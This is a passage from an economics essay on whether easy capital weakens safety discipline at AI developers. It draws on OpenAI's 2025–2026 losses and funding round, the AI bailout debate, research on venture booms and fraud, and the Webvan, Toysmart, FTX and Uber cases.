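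This discipline has two drawbacks for safety. It works because the first lender pays less attention, and an inattentive lender is also less likely to notice careless testing. It also discourages good projects that take a long time to pay off. Dewatripont and Maskin show that an economy can get stuck with small lenders and quick projects even when everyone would be better off with large lenders and slower, more profitable projects. AI safety research may be one of those slow projects, so a stricter funding market could cut it along with wasteful projects.

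How many investors a firm has therefore matters less than who pays for its next stage. Small AI start-ups usually need a new fund to lead each round, whereas the largest developers need sums that only a few dozen investors can supply. Many of those investors already own shares in these developers, so their situation is closer to that of a firm with a single lender.

### OpenAI's losses and its latest round

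OpenAI depends on repeated refinancing. Zitron (2026) reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the company's audited accounts for 2025, which the *Financial Times* verified, show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Research and development made up more than half of the costs. The eightfold increase in the title refers to the net loss, which rose to $38.5 billion. But that figure reflects $41.55 billion in changes to the estimated value of investors' convertible interests and warrants, which used no cash. The operating loss is a better guide to how much money OpenAI needs from its backers, and it rose to about 2.4 times its 2024 level of $8.78 billion.

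The losses have grown since. OpenAI lost another $13.5 billion from operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026) also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power through 2030 at $750 billion.

Investors used to offer OpenAI more than it asked for, but this autumn they hesitated. In September the company set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), less than it lost from operations in the third quarter alone. At the start of December it was still looking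 for the rest. The complaints Landymore reports were about OpenAI's finances rather than harm to users. Investors disliked how fast it was spending and how opaque its accounts were, and they remembered that in September it had put its annualised revenue almost $20 billion below what it had told them a month earlier.

A company with a completely soft budget constraint would not have had to lower its target. But the money it raised seems to have come partly from investors with existing stakes to protect. A financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part, and that closing the deal had involved "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

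Existing investors might pay when new ones refuse because a rescue also protects the shares they already own. Suppose a company offers new shares for 100 that will probably be worth 90. A new investor would decline. But an investor whose old shares will be worth 40 if the company survives, and nothing if it closes, would put in 100 and probably end up with 130. This holds only if that investor's money determines whether the company survives. Otherwise each shareholder would prefer to let another one pay, which may be why investors had to be pressured.

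### Suppliers that fund their customers

Microsoft has a further reason to keep OpenAI going, because it is both a major shareholder and a major supplier. According to Zitron, OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of its total costs. Of this, $10.59 billion was for research and development, probably mostly for training models, and about $6 billion was for serving customers. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year. The accounts do not show whose investment paid for these purchases, but anyone who invested in OpenAI indirectly helped pay Microsoft.

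In the earlier example, a lender that required a 10% return would close the project if an incident cut the project's payoff by more than 5. Suppose the backer is instead a cloud company that expects to make a profit of 20 from renting servers to the project in its second year. It would accept a final payoff as low as 90, so an incident would have to cut the payoff by more than 25 before the company closed the project.

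That profit gives the cloud company a reason to rescue a failing firm only if the servers would otherwise stand idle. When computing power is scarce, the cloud company can rent them to somebody else and be as strict as any other investor. After a downturn, it may have idle data centres and few other customers, and so gain most from a rescue just as financial investors are leaving. Supplier finance may therefore soften budgets little during a boom and much more after it.

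But a supplier that has borrowed heavily may not be able to afford a rescue. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Schiff (2026) describes smaller infrastructure companies that borrow billions against their chips, data centres and expected rent. If a large tenant failed, its landlord might fail too, and the landlord's lenders would take losses. Casar complains in the resolution that federal regulators have not looked closely at such circular arrangements. These arrangements are also the main reason anyone thinks a government might have to step in.

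### Would a government step in?

The dispute over a government rescue began on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Under a backstop, taxpayers would cover lenders' losses if a borrower defaulted, so lenders would charge less. Friar soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure commitments. Tangermann reports in *No Bailouts* that David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, said there would be no federal bailout and that other companies would take a failed developer's place.

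OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). Trump administration officials told reporters that an AI backstop was not under consideration (Bloomberg, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

The argument returned as the industry's debts grew. On 28 October 2026 two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, presented a resolution against rescuing insolvent AI companies or the financial firms exposed to them. It rules out emergency Federal Reserve loans, capital injections and debt guarantees, and calls for ordinary bankruptcy instead. It also argues that the 2008 rescues encouraged excessive risk-taking because they came without serious accountability, a claim close to Kornai's. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big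 Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, also urges policymakers to prepare to refuse a rescue. Schiff, a Democratic senator, warned in November that investors may be gambling on a rescue like that of 2008.

Like the lender's threat never to pay twice, these refusals are easy to make beforehand, but breaking them may look sensible once a crisis arrives. The House resolution wouldn't prevent such a reversal even if it passed, because it is nonbinding (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). Schiff recalls that in 2008 officials who had called the mortgage problem contained later begged Congress for a bailout, and that both parties reluctantly approved it.

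A government may also be a softer backer than a bank because it counts benefits that a bank ignores. Suppose it requires a 2% return and thinks closing the project would cost the economy 30. It would accept a payoff as low as 72, so an incident would end the project only if it cut the payoff by more than 43. But a government is also the only backer with a reason to count harm to outsiders. If it expected the finished project to do 50 of damage to the public, it would close the project even if the payoff were still 115.

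There are good reasons to doubt that a rescue would come, or that it would save the developer. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, argues that technology has no equivalent of a bank that is too big to fail, and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. Customers can move to another model fairly easily, whereas a bank's collapse freezes other people's money. A government worried about the financial system could protect lenders and still let the developer's shareholders lose everything. Rescuing a company that had just caused a disaster would also be harder than rescuing one caught in a general crash. But the careless practice may survive bankruptcy even though the investors lost their money, because a reorganised company can keep its staff, products and testing methods under new owners.

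If lenders expect a rescue, they should charge AI companies less interest than the companies' finances justify. Economists have looked for such a discount among large banks. Schiff offers no evidence of one for AI companies, and the 15% yield on CoreWeave's bonds suggests that its lenders, at least, are not counting on a federal rescue.

### Start-ups that survive without growing

Companies too small to attract a government rescue can also have soft budget constraints. After Japan's property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, banks kept renewing loans to firms that could not repay them, partly to avoid admitting their own losses. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (2008), by Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap, found that healthy firms invested and hired less in industries where these "zombie" firms were common. The zombies kept workers and customers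 that would otherwise have moved to better firms.

People in the venture business now use the same word for start-ups that neither grow nor close, but many of those companies are not being rescued. Unicorns that have not raised money since the last boom, for example, are not living on new funding rounds. Suppose a company raised $100 million in 2021 and spent $40 million a year more than it earned. It would run out of money in two and a half years. If it cut that gap to $10 million from the beginning, the money would last ten years. The company would survive by shrinking, as firms are supposed to do under a hard budget constraint.

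In the soft version, a start-up's existing investors fund a small extra round at the old price, when no new investor would pay that much. The investors avoid recording a loss, and the company gets another year. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI start-ups survive this way.

Either kind of surviving firm could endanger its users. A chatbot company with only four remaining employees can keep its product online long after the person who tested it has left, and the company has few assets to lose in a lawsuit. Under a hard budget constraint, lack of money caused the problem, and more capital might have prevented it.

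### Patience or softness

Investors who fund losses are often just waiting for profits. Amazon, founded in 1994, did not make a full-year profit until 2003, and its early shareholders had invested to make money. A project that costs 100 this year and 100 next year and then returns 260 is worth starting, but halfway through, its losses look the same as those of Dewatripont and Maskin's poor project. Both have spent 100, earned nothing and need another 100. Knowing what it knows now, the investor would start the first project again but not the second.

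OpenAI's accounts give some support to each reading. Its operating loss for each dollar of revenue fell from $2.37 in 2024 to $1.60 in 2025, as it should if the business is growing into its costs. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, a report by The Next Web (November 2026), suggests that the ratio fell to about $1.35 in the third quarter of 2026. But OpenAI's losses are not entirely an investment in future models, because even without any research and development it would have lost about $1.7 billion in 2025, up from $1 billion in 2024.

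Patient investment would not settle the worry about safety. At the halfway point, an investor that requires a 10% return would keep funding the patient project unless an incident cut its payoff by more than 150. A company with excellent prospects can therefore survive a far worse incident than a company with poor prospects that its lenders keep funding. But the stronger company's owners also have more to lose, which gives them a reason to take care, as in Shavell's model.

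The two explanations predict different responses to bad news. If expected profits fall, patient investors offer less money at a lower valuation, and the company has to cut its plans. Under a soft budget constraint, the company's existing backers respond to a larger deficit by providing more money, on terms that new investors refuse, and the company keeps spending as before.

After the bad news about revenue, OpenAI lowered the target for its autumn funding round by a third and its valuation by about a tenth. So far, this looks more like investors losing patience than a rescue. The case that OpenAI has a soft budget constraint would become much stronger if existing shareholders and suppliers filled the rest of the round on their own and the company kept to its $750 billion of computing commitments.

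Even that would show only that backers protect OpenAI from business losses. Establishing that this protection affects safety would require evidence of what managers expected, such as internal messages about skipping a test because investors would cover the consequences. Without such evidence, researchers could study developers that lose a rich backer for reasons unrelated to safety, and see whether they start testing more carefully or test less to save money.

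## Funding booms: riskier ventures and thinner checks

A hot funding market, in which investors fund unusually many ventures or pay unusually high prices for them, can change which companies get started and make investors look less closely at what they are buying. These effects begin much earlier than those of a backer's willingness to rescue a company, which matters only once the company is in trouble.

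### Riskier, or just worse?

The usual complaint about funding booms is that money goes to bad companies. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tested this on 12,285 US start-ups that raised their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2004, and followed them through 2010. They measured how hot the market was by counting the other start-ups that raised a first round in the same quarter. The table compares start-ups funded in the busier half of the quarters with those funded in the quieter half. Its last three rows cover only start-ups that went public.

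| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing, before new money | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors were taking bigger gambles during funding booms. If investors had merely lowered their standards, more start-ups would have failed, but the successful ones would not have been worth more. A rough calculation is consistent with this conclusion. Multiplying the share of start-ups that went public by the average value of those that did gives about $38 million per start-up funded in a busy quarter and $26 million per start-up funded in a quiet one, although this ignores acquisitions and the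 level of the stock market.

The pattern remains among start-ups in the same industry and broad period, after adjusting for age, location and the size of the first round. Moving from a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) raises the chance of failure from 20% to 35%. Among companies that listed in the same year, the same move adds about $54 million to the value at listing. However, much of the effect on failure comes from the internet bubble. Leaving out start-ups that raised their first money in 1998–2000 cuts that estimate by more than half, while the estimate for listing values barely changes.

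The extra failures may have another cause. A start-up that raises its first round at the top of a boom often needs its second when funding is scarce, so it may close even if it wasn't an unusual gamble when it was first funded. These harsher conditions might even mean that the companies that survive are better. But investors in busy quarters also picked younger companies, and they could see a company's age when they invested, so part of the change was probably in which companies they chose.

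Inexperienced investors who arrive during booms don't explain the result either, because the same firms changed their behaviour over the cycle. Venture firms that had made at least five investments in the previous two years had more failures in hot markets, but also more valuable successes. Less experienced firms also had more failures, but no statistically clear gain in value. First-time funds now raise little of the new venture money, so novice venture capitalists are probably a minor worry in AI. The hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds in the largest AI rounds are harder to judge, since few of them were investing in young start-ups during the period Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied.

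To test whether the money caused the risk-taking or risky new technologies attracted the money, the researchers looked for increases in venture funding that were unrelated to the ideas on offer. They used the sums that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, but they raise money from the same pension funds and endowments as venture capital, and these institutions tend to set a single budget for all private investments. Venture funds therefore get more money when buyout funds do, even when there are no new inventions to back. Compared with venture activity overall, the extra activity predicted in this way had a similar effect on failures and more than twice the effect on listing values. The method would mislead if whatever increased buyout fundraising, such as cheap credit, also affected start-ups two years later in some other way.

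Booms in other kinds of investment can produce worse assets. Povel, Sertsios and colleagues found in *Boom and Gloom* that US hotels built during construction booms did worse than other hotels, and that those built in local booms continued to do worse for decades. The evidence was consistent with builders copying one another. Unlike a start-up, a hotel has no chance of a spectacular payoff to offset the risk of a bad investment. AI data centres may be more like hotels than start-ups in this respect.

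All of these results concern business risk, and none measure external harm. Funding more long shots could plausibly increase external harm, because younger companies may have fewer people testing their products and newer products can fail in ways that nobody has seen before. But a long shot can also be a new method of making AI safer that investors would refuse to fund in an ordinary year.

### How a sound project can lose its funding

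*Financing Risk and Bubbles of Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2011) explains the gambling by financing risk, the risk that later investors will not fund a project that still needs money. Financing risk closes sound companies, whereas a soft budget constraint keeps poor ones open. The theory starts from projects that need more money than any one investor will put in, so today's investor depends on later ones. If later investors seem likely to stay away, the start-up will be in a weak position when it tries to sell itself to a larger company, because it will be running out of cash and the buyer will have less to fear from it as a competitor. That lowers what the start-up is worth today, so today's investor refuses too. As in a bank run, each person's fear that the others will leave is a good reason to leave first. Funding can stop in this way even if nobody has learned anything bad about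 the project, everyone is rational and capital is unlimited.

Suppose an experiment costs 10 and has a 20% chance of working. If it works, the company needs another 40 and then earns 100. An investor who pays in stages expects to make 2, because a 20% chance of gaining 60 is worth 12 and the experiment costs 10. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that no one will provide the second payment even after a successful experiment. The chance of gaining 60 is then worth only 9, which is less than the experiment costs, so the project doesn't get started.

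The investor could remove this danger by handing over all 50 at the start. But a company with 40 in the bank may spend it even after the experiment fails, and if it would, the investor loses 30 on average. A safer project can be profitable even when fully funded at the start. If its experiment has a 90% chance of working and the finished product earns 60, the investor expects to make 8 by paying in stages and 4 by paying everything in advance. Financing risk therefore most affects unusual projects, for which stopping after bad news is most valuable, and these projects get funded only when money is plentiful.

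Rhodes-Kropf told Mayor, in *Radical innovation needs a ‘hot market.’ So now what?*, that investors in hot markets fund more radical ventures in addition to everything they would have funded anyway. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore warn governments to be careful about damping investment cycles, since some new technologies may need a boom to get started.

Easy funding can both help and harm safety. A company that expects to raise its next round easily has less need to rush out a product to impress investors, and can spend longer on testing. But Rhodes-Kropf advises founders who fear a downturn to raise more money, and to raise it sooner. A founder who does this during a boom is protected from a collapse in funding, but also avoids the scrutiny investors would have applied at the next round. The theory implies that investors should preserve that scrutiny by investing smaller amounts at a time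 when later funding looks certain. In the 1985–2004 data, however, the average first round was $5.9 million in busy quarters and $4.3 million in quiet ones, so investors may have been giving up some control when they had the least reason to.

### When checking pays

Investors can also examine a company before they invest, but they have less reason to in good times. *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) shows why this would be true even of rational investors.

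Suppose a thorough check costs 2 and reveals for certain whether a project is good or bad. A bad project loses 30. If 20% of projects are bad, checking one saves 6 on average, so it is worth doing. If only 5% are bad, it saves 1.5, and the investor does better to skip it and accept the occasional loss. With *b* as the share of bad projects, *L* as the loss on each and *m* as the cost of the check, checking beats funding blindly when

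*bL* > *m*

which here means when more than about 6.7% of projects are bad. There is a limit at the other end as well. If a good project earns 20 and more than 90% of projects are bad, finding a good one isn't worth the cost of looking, and the investor turns everyone away unseen.

Before checking a project, investors can see the company's published results for free, but the manager of a bad project can falsify them. Falsifying results takes effort and may lead to punishment, so it is worthwhile only if a good report would get the project funded without a check and a bad report would not.

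For example, suppose that 80% of good projects produce a good report, as do 30% of bad projects when the manager is honest and 60% when the manager cheats. Suppose also that cheating is worth the risk when investors believe the report. Povel and colleagues' formulas then give the following pattern.

| Share of projects that are bad | What investors do | Managers of bad projects who cheat |
|---|---|---|
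| Above 16% | Check everyone, or refuse everyone if good projects are very rare | None |
| 8.7% to 16% | Check all bad reports and some good ones | Some |
| 3.4% to 8.7% | Trust good reports and check bad ones | All |
| 2% to 3.4% | Trust good reports and check some bad ones | Some |
| Below 2% | Fund everyone without checking | None |

Cheating is therefore most common when times are good but not exceptionally good. Investors' checks would catch it in a gloomy market, and a company with poor results can raise money without cheating in a euphoric one.

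Cheaper checks can lead more managers to cheat. If 2.5% of projects are bad, about 48% of their managers cheat when a check costs 2, and all of them cheat when it costs 1. Investors who used to let some bad reports through now look into every one, so managers have more reason to avoid producing a bad report. Stricter disclosure can similarly increase cheating if it makes investors trust reports more without making the reports harder to falsify.

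The model also accounts for the wave of scandals that tends to follow a boom. Investors are slow to learn that conditions have changed. If they believe 5% of projects are bad, they trust good reports and expect about 4% of the companies they fund on that basis to be bad. If the true share has risen to 20%, about 16% of those companies will be bad.

This account explains well how investors come to miss bad investments, but it applies less directly to unsafe AI because the loss *L* includes only what the investor loses. Suppose a safety audit costs 2, one developer in five is careless, and carelessness would cost the investor 5. The audit would save the investor only 1 on average, so a rational investor would skip it in a slump as well as in a boom. Investors would then be neglecting safety because premise 1 fails. A boom could still reduce safety by accident, because investors who check a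 company's finances less closely are less likely to notice that it has no one in charge of testing.

The size of the largest AI rounds is also evidence against the theory. An investor who puts $1 billion into one company can expect to gain from spending a few million dollars on an examination, even if the chance of finding a serious problem is under 1%. Thin checks at that scale would need another explanation, such as rounds closing in a hurry. Another possibility is that in a round with fifty investors, each pays the full cost of its own check but gets only a fiftieth of the benefit, so each leaves the checking to the others.

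### Fraud and optimism in stock-market listings

The 1990s provide a rough test of the theory. Povel and colleagues note that investors were more enthusiastic about internet companies than about telecommunications companies, and that investors still read the telecommunications companies' accounts. Investigators later uncovered little false reporting at internet companies but a great deal at telecommunications companies, including WorldCom, Qwest and Global Crossing.

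Wang, Winton and Yu (2010) looked for the same pattern among companies going public in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*. Fraud became more likely as investors grew more optimistic about an industry, but less likely when their optimism was extreme. Investors' monitoring and executives' short-term pay both helped explain the pattern. The sample covered US listings from 1995 to 2005, according to the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* (2013). Winton explains there that "if investors are really optimistic, there's no need to commit fraud." He also says that closer scrutiny of telecoms helped expose the fraud there, so part of the difference between the two industries may reflect how much fraud was detected.

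If the theory applies to AI, companies should be more tempted to mislead investors as euphoria fades into ordinary optimism. This is roughly what happened in the third quarter of 2026, when AI funding fell but remained very high by past standards. Companies could exaggerate their safety claims, among other things, but only if investors have begun to care about them.

### Boards that founders control

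*Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) directly links the funding market to later misconduct. It covers 614 cases in which regulators, prosecutors, investors or the press accused a US venture-backed start-up of fraud, meaning a serious misrepresentation of its finances, technology or customers. All the start-ups were founded in 2000 or later. Some of the cases were dismissed, so the sample consists of plausible allegations rather than proven crimes.

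For each start-up, they measured how highly investors valued other early-stage companies in the same industry in the year of the start-up's first funding round. An increase of one standard deviation in these valuations went with a 27% higher rate of later fraud. When they isolated the effect of money with a buyout-fund method like Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's, the increase was 139%, from a base of just under 1% of start-ups. The large gap between the two estimates is a reason for caution about the second. Neither estimate fully accounts for the fact that investors are more likely to sue when they have lost money, as those who bought at the top of a boom usually have.

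Dyck and colleagues think that hot markets encourage fraud because investors competing for a deal give up the means to supervise the company. Start-ups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely than others to commit fraud later. Each additional investor was associated with an 8.4% higher likelihood of fraud, as was each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of nontraditional investors, such as hedge funds and mutual funds. These are correlations, but most held when the researchers compared the same company at different times. The founders' age, education and sex predicted very little.

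The share of boards that venture capitalists controlled after the second funding round fell from 60% in 2003 to 25% in 2013, according to earlier research that Dyck and colleagues cite, although the trend has flattened since about 2018. Newly public companies with venture backing were more likely than other newly public companies to face a fraud suit within two years, and nearly all of that difference arose after 2012. Venture capitalists' reputation as strict supervisors seems to rest largely on an earlier period.

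The best-funded AI developers have several of the features that predict fraud, including many shareholders and a great deal of money from outside the venture industry. But they attract far more attention from journalists and regulators than ordinary start-ups, which should make deception harder to sustain.

Fraud is still different from external harm. In cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, investors were victims 89% of the time and the general public 6.5%. The public was a victim in 22% of the criminal cases. Theranos, the best-known company to do both kinds of damage, misled investors about its blood tests and gave patients wrong results. A company can also be honest with its shareholders while selling them a stake in something dangerous.

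What happened to the founders afterwards may matter more for selection. In the six years after an accusation, they started as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders whom nobody had accused. If investors will fund someone again after an accusation of deceiving investors, there is little reason to expect them to refuse someone whose product harmed strangers. (The figure covers all accused founders, including some who may have done nothing wrong.)

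### Small bets with little supervision

Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, trace some of investors' light supervision to technology that made starting a company cheaper, rather than to an excess of money. When a first experiment costs little, an investor can put small sums into many start-ups, provide limited governance to each and abandon those whose early results disappoint, an approach known in the business as "spray and pray".

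Such start-ups have hard budget constraints, since their investors are quick to drop them, but almost no one monitors their behavior. A careless chatbot company will lose its funding if nobody uses its chatbot, but may keep it if people do. This description fits small companies that build products on other firms' AI models much better than it fits the developers of those models, whose experiments are among the most expensive in the history of business. Making capital scarcer would not bring back supervision at the small companies, because their experiments would still be cheap.

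### The dot-com boom

In *Was There Too Little Entry During the Dot Com Era?* (2007), Brent Goldfarb, David Kirsch and David Miller used business plans that founders had sent to a venture capital firm to study internet companies of the late 1990s. They found that about 48% of the companies survived for five years, which was as good as or better than the rate in other new industries, despite the companies' reputation for failure. The problem, in their view, was the belief that an internet company had to "get big fast" to shut out its rivals. This belief led investors to put large sums into a few companies with enormous plans and neglect smaller businesses that could have made a modest living.

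The online grocer Webvan followed this strategy. It began deliveries around San Francisco in June 1999 from a huge automated warehouse. The next month, before it could know whether the warehouse would be profitable, it signed a contract worth about $1 billion to build 26 more. It raised $375 million on the stock market that November and closed in July 2001 after losing more than $800 million.

Webvan is evidence for the fourth premise, that abundant capital raises the reward for speed. Investors paid for expansion, so the company expanded before it had tested its first site. Webvan is also some evidence for the second premise, since investors' money covered losses that would have stopped a grocer with an ordinary bank loan. The practice ended within about two years because the money ran out, without action by courts or regulators. The damage fell mostly on shareholders, about 2,000 employees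 who lost their jobs, and unpaid suppliers.

AI developers also commit to huge construction projects based on expected demand, as OpenAI has done with computing power. But while a poorly tested warehouse delivers the wrong groceries, a poorly tested AI model can harm people who aren't customers, and that harm doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Running out of money is therefore a much less dependable check on hasty AI development.

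Toysmart, an online toy shop that Disney controlled, shows how the end of a boom can put customer data at risk. The company had promised never to share customers' personal information, but when it ran out of money in 2000, it advertised its customer records for sale, including details of children. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, sued to stop the sale, then agreed to a settlement that would have allowed a sale to a similar business. State attorneys general objected to that too, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the records destroyed.

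The boom helped create Toysmart, but the company broke its promise because it had run out of money. Its case is therefore evidence against the idea that scarce capital makes companies behave better. A failing firm has no future customers to lose, and its managers owe its creditors whatever they can get for its property. Regulators and a wealthy parent with a family brand to protect stopped the sale, and in 2005 Congress changed bankruptcy law to give customers' data more protection in such sales. A failing chatbot company would have years of private conversations to sell, which are more sensitive than a list of toy purchases. It might also sell its model to a buyer with fewer scruples.

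### The crypto boom

In the cryptocurrency boom of 2020–2022, professional investors put large sums into companies they had hardly examined. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, raised close to $2 billion, and in January 2022 investors valued it at $32 billion. It went bankrupt that November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, take billions of dollars of customers' deposits.

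Matt Huang, a founder of the investment firm Paradigm, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023 that the firm had put $278 million into FTX. Huang had worried that FTX lacked a proper board and had asked about its relationship with Alameda. Bankman-Fried resisted giving investors board seats, and Paradigm invested anyway. John Ray, who took over FTX after its collapse and had earlier handled the remains of Enron, told the bankruptcy court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many of FTX's companies had never held a board meeting, which an investor could have found out by asking for the minutes.

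At Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024, the judge put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for shareholders and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders. The shareholders and lenders could have checked the companies' finances, but they had much less at stake than the customers, who couldn't. Most customers later recovered the dollar value of their accounts at November 2022 prices, plus interest. Someone who had held one bitcoin had a claim for about $17,000, but a bitcoin cost more than $60,000 by the time a court approved the repayments in October 2024. Part of the repayment money came from the AI boom, because Bankman-Fried's companies had bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic, which the bankruptcy managers sold for about $1.3 billion.

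The FTX case supports the weakest part of the second premise, the assumption that investors won't insist on changes. Paradigm had noticed a problem but wanted a share of the company more than it wanted the problem fixed. The case also gives the third premise some support, because FTX's $32 billion valuation and famous backers reassured customers. But abundant capital doesn't explain why the misconduct began. According to one of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, the software change that let Alameda run up a debt to FTX dated from 2019, two years before the big funding rounds.

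Customers ended the practice by withdrawing their money in a panic over a few days, and criminal courts dealt with the people responsible. AI has no good equivalent of either. Chatbot users have no deposits to withdraw, so bad news gives them no reason to leave all at once. Prosecutors could charge Bankman-Fried with fraud, a long-established crime, but releasing a model after too little testing may not break any criminal law.

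Token sales, in which the public bought newly created digital coins to finance a project, had even fewer checks. Satis Group, a firm that advised on such sales, estimated in *Cryptoasset Market Coverage Initiation* (2018) that 78% of the offerings it examined from 2017 were scams. But those offerings attracted only about 11% of the money, so buyers as a group were better at avoiding fraud than the 78% figure suggests. Satis had a commercial interest in distinguishing its clients from other issuers, and its definition of a scam relied partly on opinion in the crypto world.

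Token buyers usually got no shares or board seat, and they couldn't withhold later payments because the project received all its money at the start. This supports the second premise in that money without conditions let dishonest projects survive their first months. Falling coin prices in 2018 cut off most of this funding, and the SEC took action against some of the larger offerings. But the comparison with AI is weak because the biggest AI developers raise money from professional investors, who receive shares and can refuse to invest again. It would be stronger if AI companies began raising large amounts from small savers, who can't inspect a laboratory and have no one to do it for them.

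## Market signals that subsidies and high valuations obscure

A careless company may also survive because nobody, including its own managers, notices how much its failures matter. According to Premise 3, abundant capital causes this by distorting the prices that would otherwise reveal how serious the failures are. An AI company depends on three such prices: what customers will pay for its product, what investors will pay for its shares, and the interest rate lenders will accept.

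### What each price can reveal

How much customers will pay depends on how well the product works for them, while share prices and interest rates depend on the company's expected profits. All three therefore largely do not reflect harm to third parties that costs the company nothing. Shareholders and lenders also weigh the same risk differently, because lenders get back at most what they are owed, while shareholders keep everything above that.

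Suppose a company owes 100, due next year. By then it has a 20% chance of being worth 1,000, a 75% chance of being worth 120, and a 5% chance of a safety disaster that leaves it worthless. Ignoring interest, the debt is worth 95 and the shares are worth 195. If the company skips some tests to release sooner, the chance of disaster doubles to 10%, but the chance of being worth 1,000 rises to 22%. The debt falls to 90 while the shares rise to about 212, so anyone watching only the share price would think the company was better run.

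Lenders should therefore give the better warning of disasters, but AI developers have little ordinary debt. Some of Anthropic's debt is convertible into shares, so its holders also gain if the company succeeds. Most of the industry's heavy borrowing pays for data centres, where lenders care about chips and rent. The high yield on CoreWeave's bonds reflects the risks of its data-centre business, not how its tenants test their models.

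### What a subsidised price conceals

Suppose a service costs 30 to provide and is worth 32 to a customer, and then a safety failure lowers its value to 25. At a price of 30, the customer leaves. If investors' money lets the company charge only 20, the customer still gains 5 from each purchase and stays. The company loses 10 on each purchase both before and after the failure, so its accounts don't change.

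If *v* is what the service was worth, *h* the loss from the failure and *p* the price, the customer stays as long as

*v* − *h* ≥ *p*

A customer who values a product at 32 tolerates a loss of up to 2 when the price is 30, and up to 12 when a subsidy lowers the price to 20. If the product's value falls to 25, the customer therefore stays at the subsidised price. A product that costs only 20 to provide would also keep its disappointed customers, but it would still be worth producing. The subsidised company is spending 30 to provide something worth 25.

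Because real customers value a service differently, a subsidy weakens the signal rather than removing it. Suppose the service is worth between 22 and 42 to a hundred potential customers, spread evenly. At a price of 30, sixty of them buy it, and only 25 stay after the failure. At a subsidised price of 20, all hundred buy it and 75 stay. The subsidised company loses a quarter of its customers instead of more than half, and new customers attracted by the low price could easily hide that loss.

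The effect also depends on what rivals charge. If a careful rival offers an undamaged service at 30, the customer gains only 2 by switching and stays with the careless company. If the rival also charges 20, the customer gains 12 and switches. Subsidies therefore protect a careless company mainly when careful rivals cannot match them, so capital weakens this signal less when every leading developer has plenty of it than when only some can get it.

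### The Uber precedent

Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive out rivals and then raising prices. Economists at the University of Chicago argued that it is rarely profitable, because the predator loses more than its smaller rivals and new competitors enter once prices rise. US courts largely agreed, and since 1993 a plaintiff has had to show that the predator was likely to recover its losses.

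*Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) argues that early venture capital investors can profit from below-cost pricing even if the start-up never earns monopoly profits. They give the start-up enough money to sell below cost and take customers from its rivals, then sell their shares to people who expect monopoly profits. Uber raised around $24 billion privately and lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before it listed in 2019. It didn't report an operating profit until 2023, but Benchmark, an early investor, had made about $5.8 billion by then.

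Wansley and Weinstein also describe how subsidised prices mislead other people. A taxi driver might buy a car to work for Uber, unaware that investors are paying part of the wages. A rival's backers might mistake the subsidy for efficiency and stop funding the rival. Their concern is competition, but the same mistake could also discourage safe practice. If a careful developer charges 33 because testing adds 3 to its costs, and keeps losing customers to a company that charges 20, its investors may conclude that the testing is the problem. They can't easily check, because a private rival need not publish its costs.

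In *AI Has an Uber Problem* (2024), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly applies the case to AI and argues that a few rich investors now choose the winners before customers can. Sidecar, which pioneered ride-hailing by phone, lost its place in the market because it could not raise enough money. O'Reilly suspects that leading AI developers, too, can meet investors' hopes only by crushing their competitors. He objects to buying customers with subsidised prices, but he accepts that training large models is expensive and approves of companies such as Tesla that spent their capital on research and factories.

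### AI prices and margins in 2026

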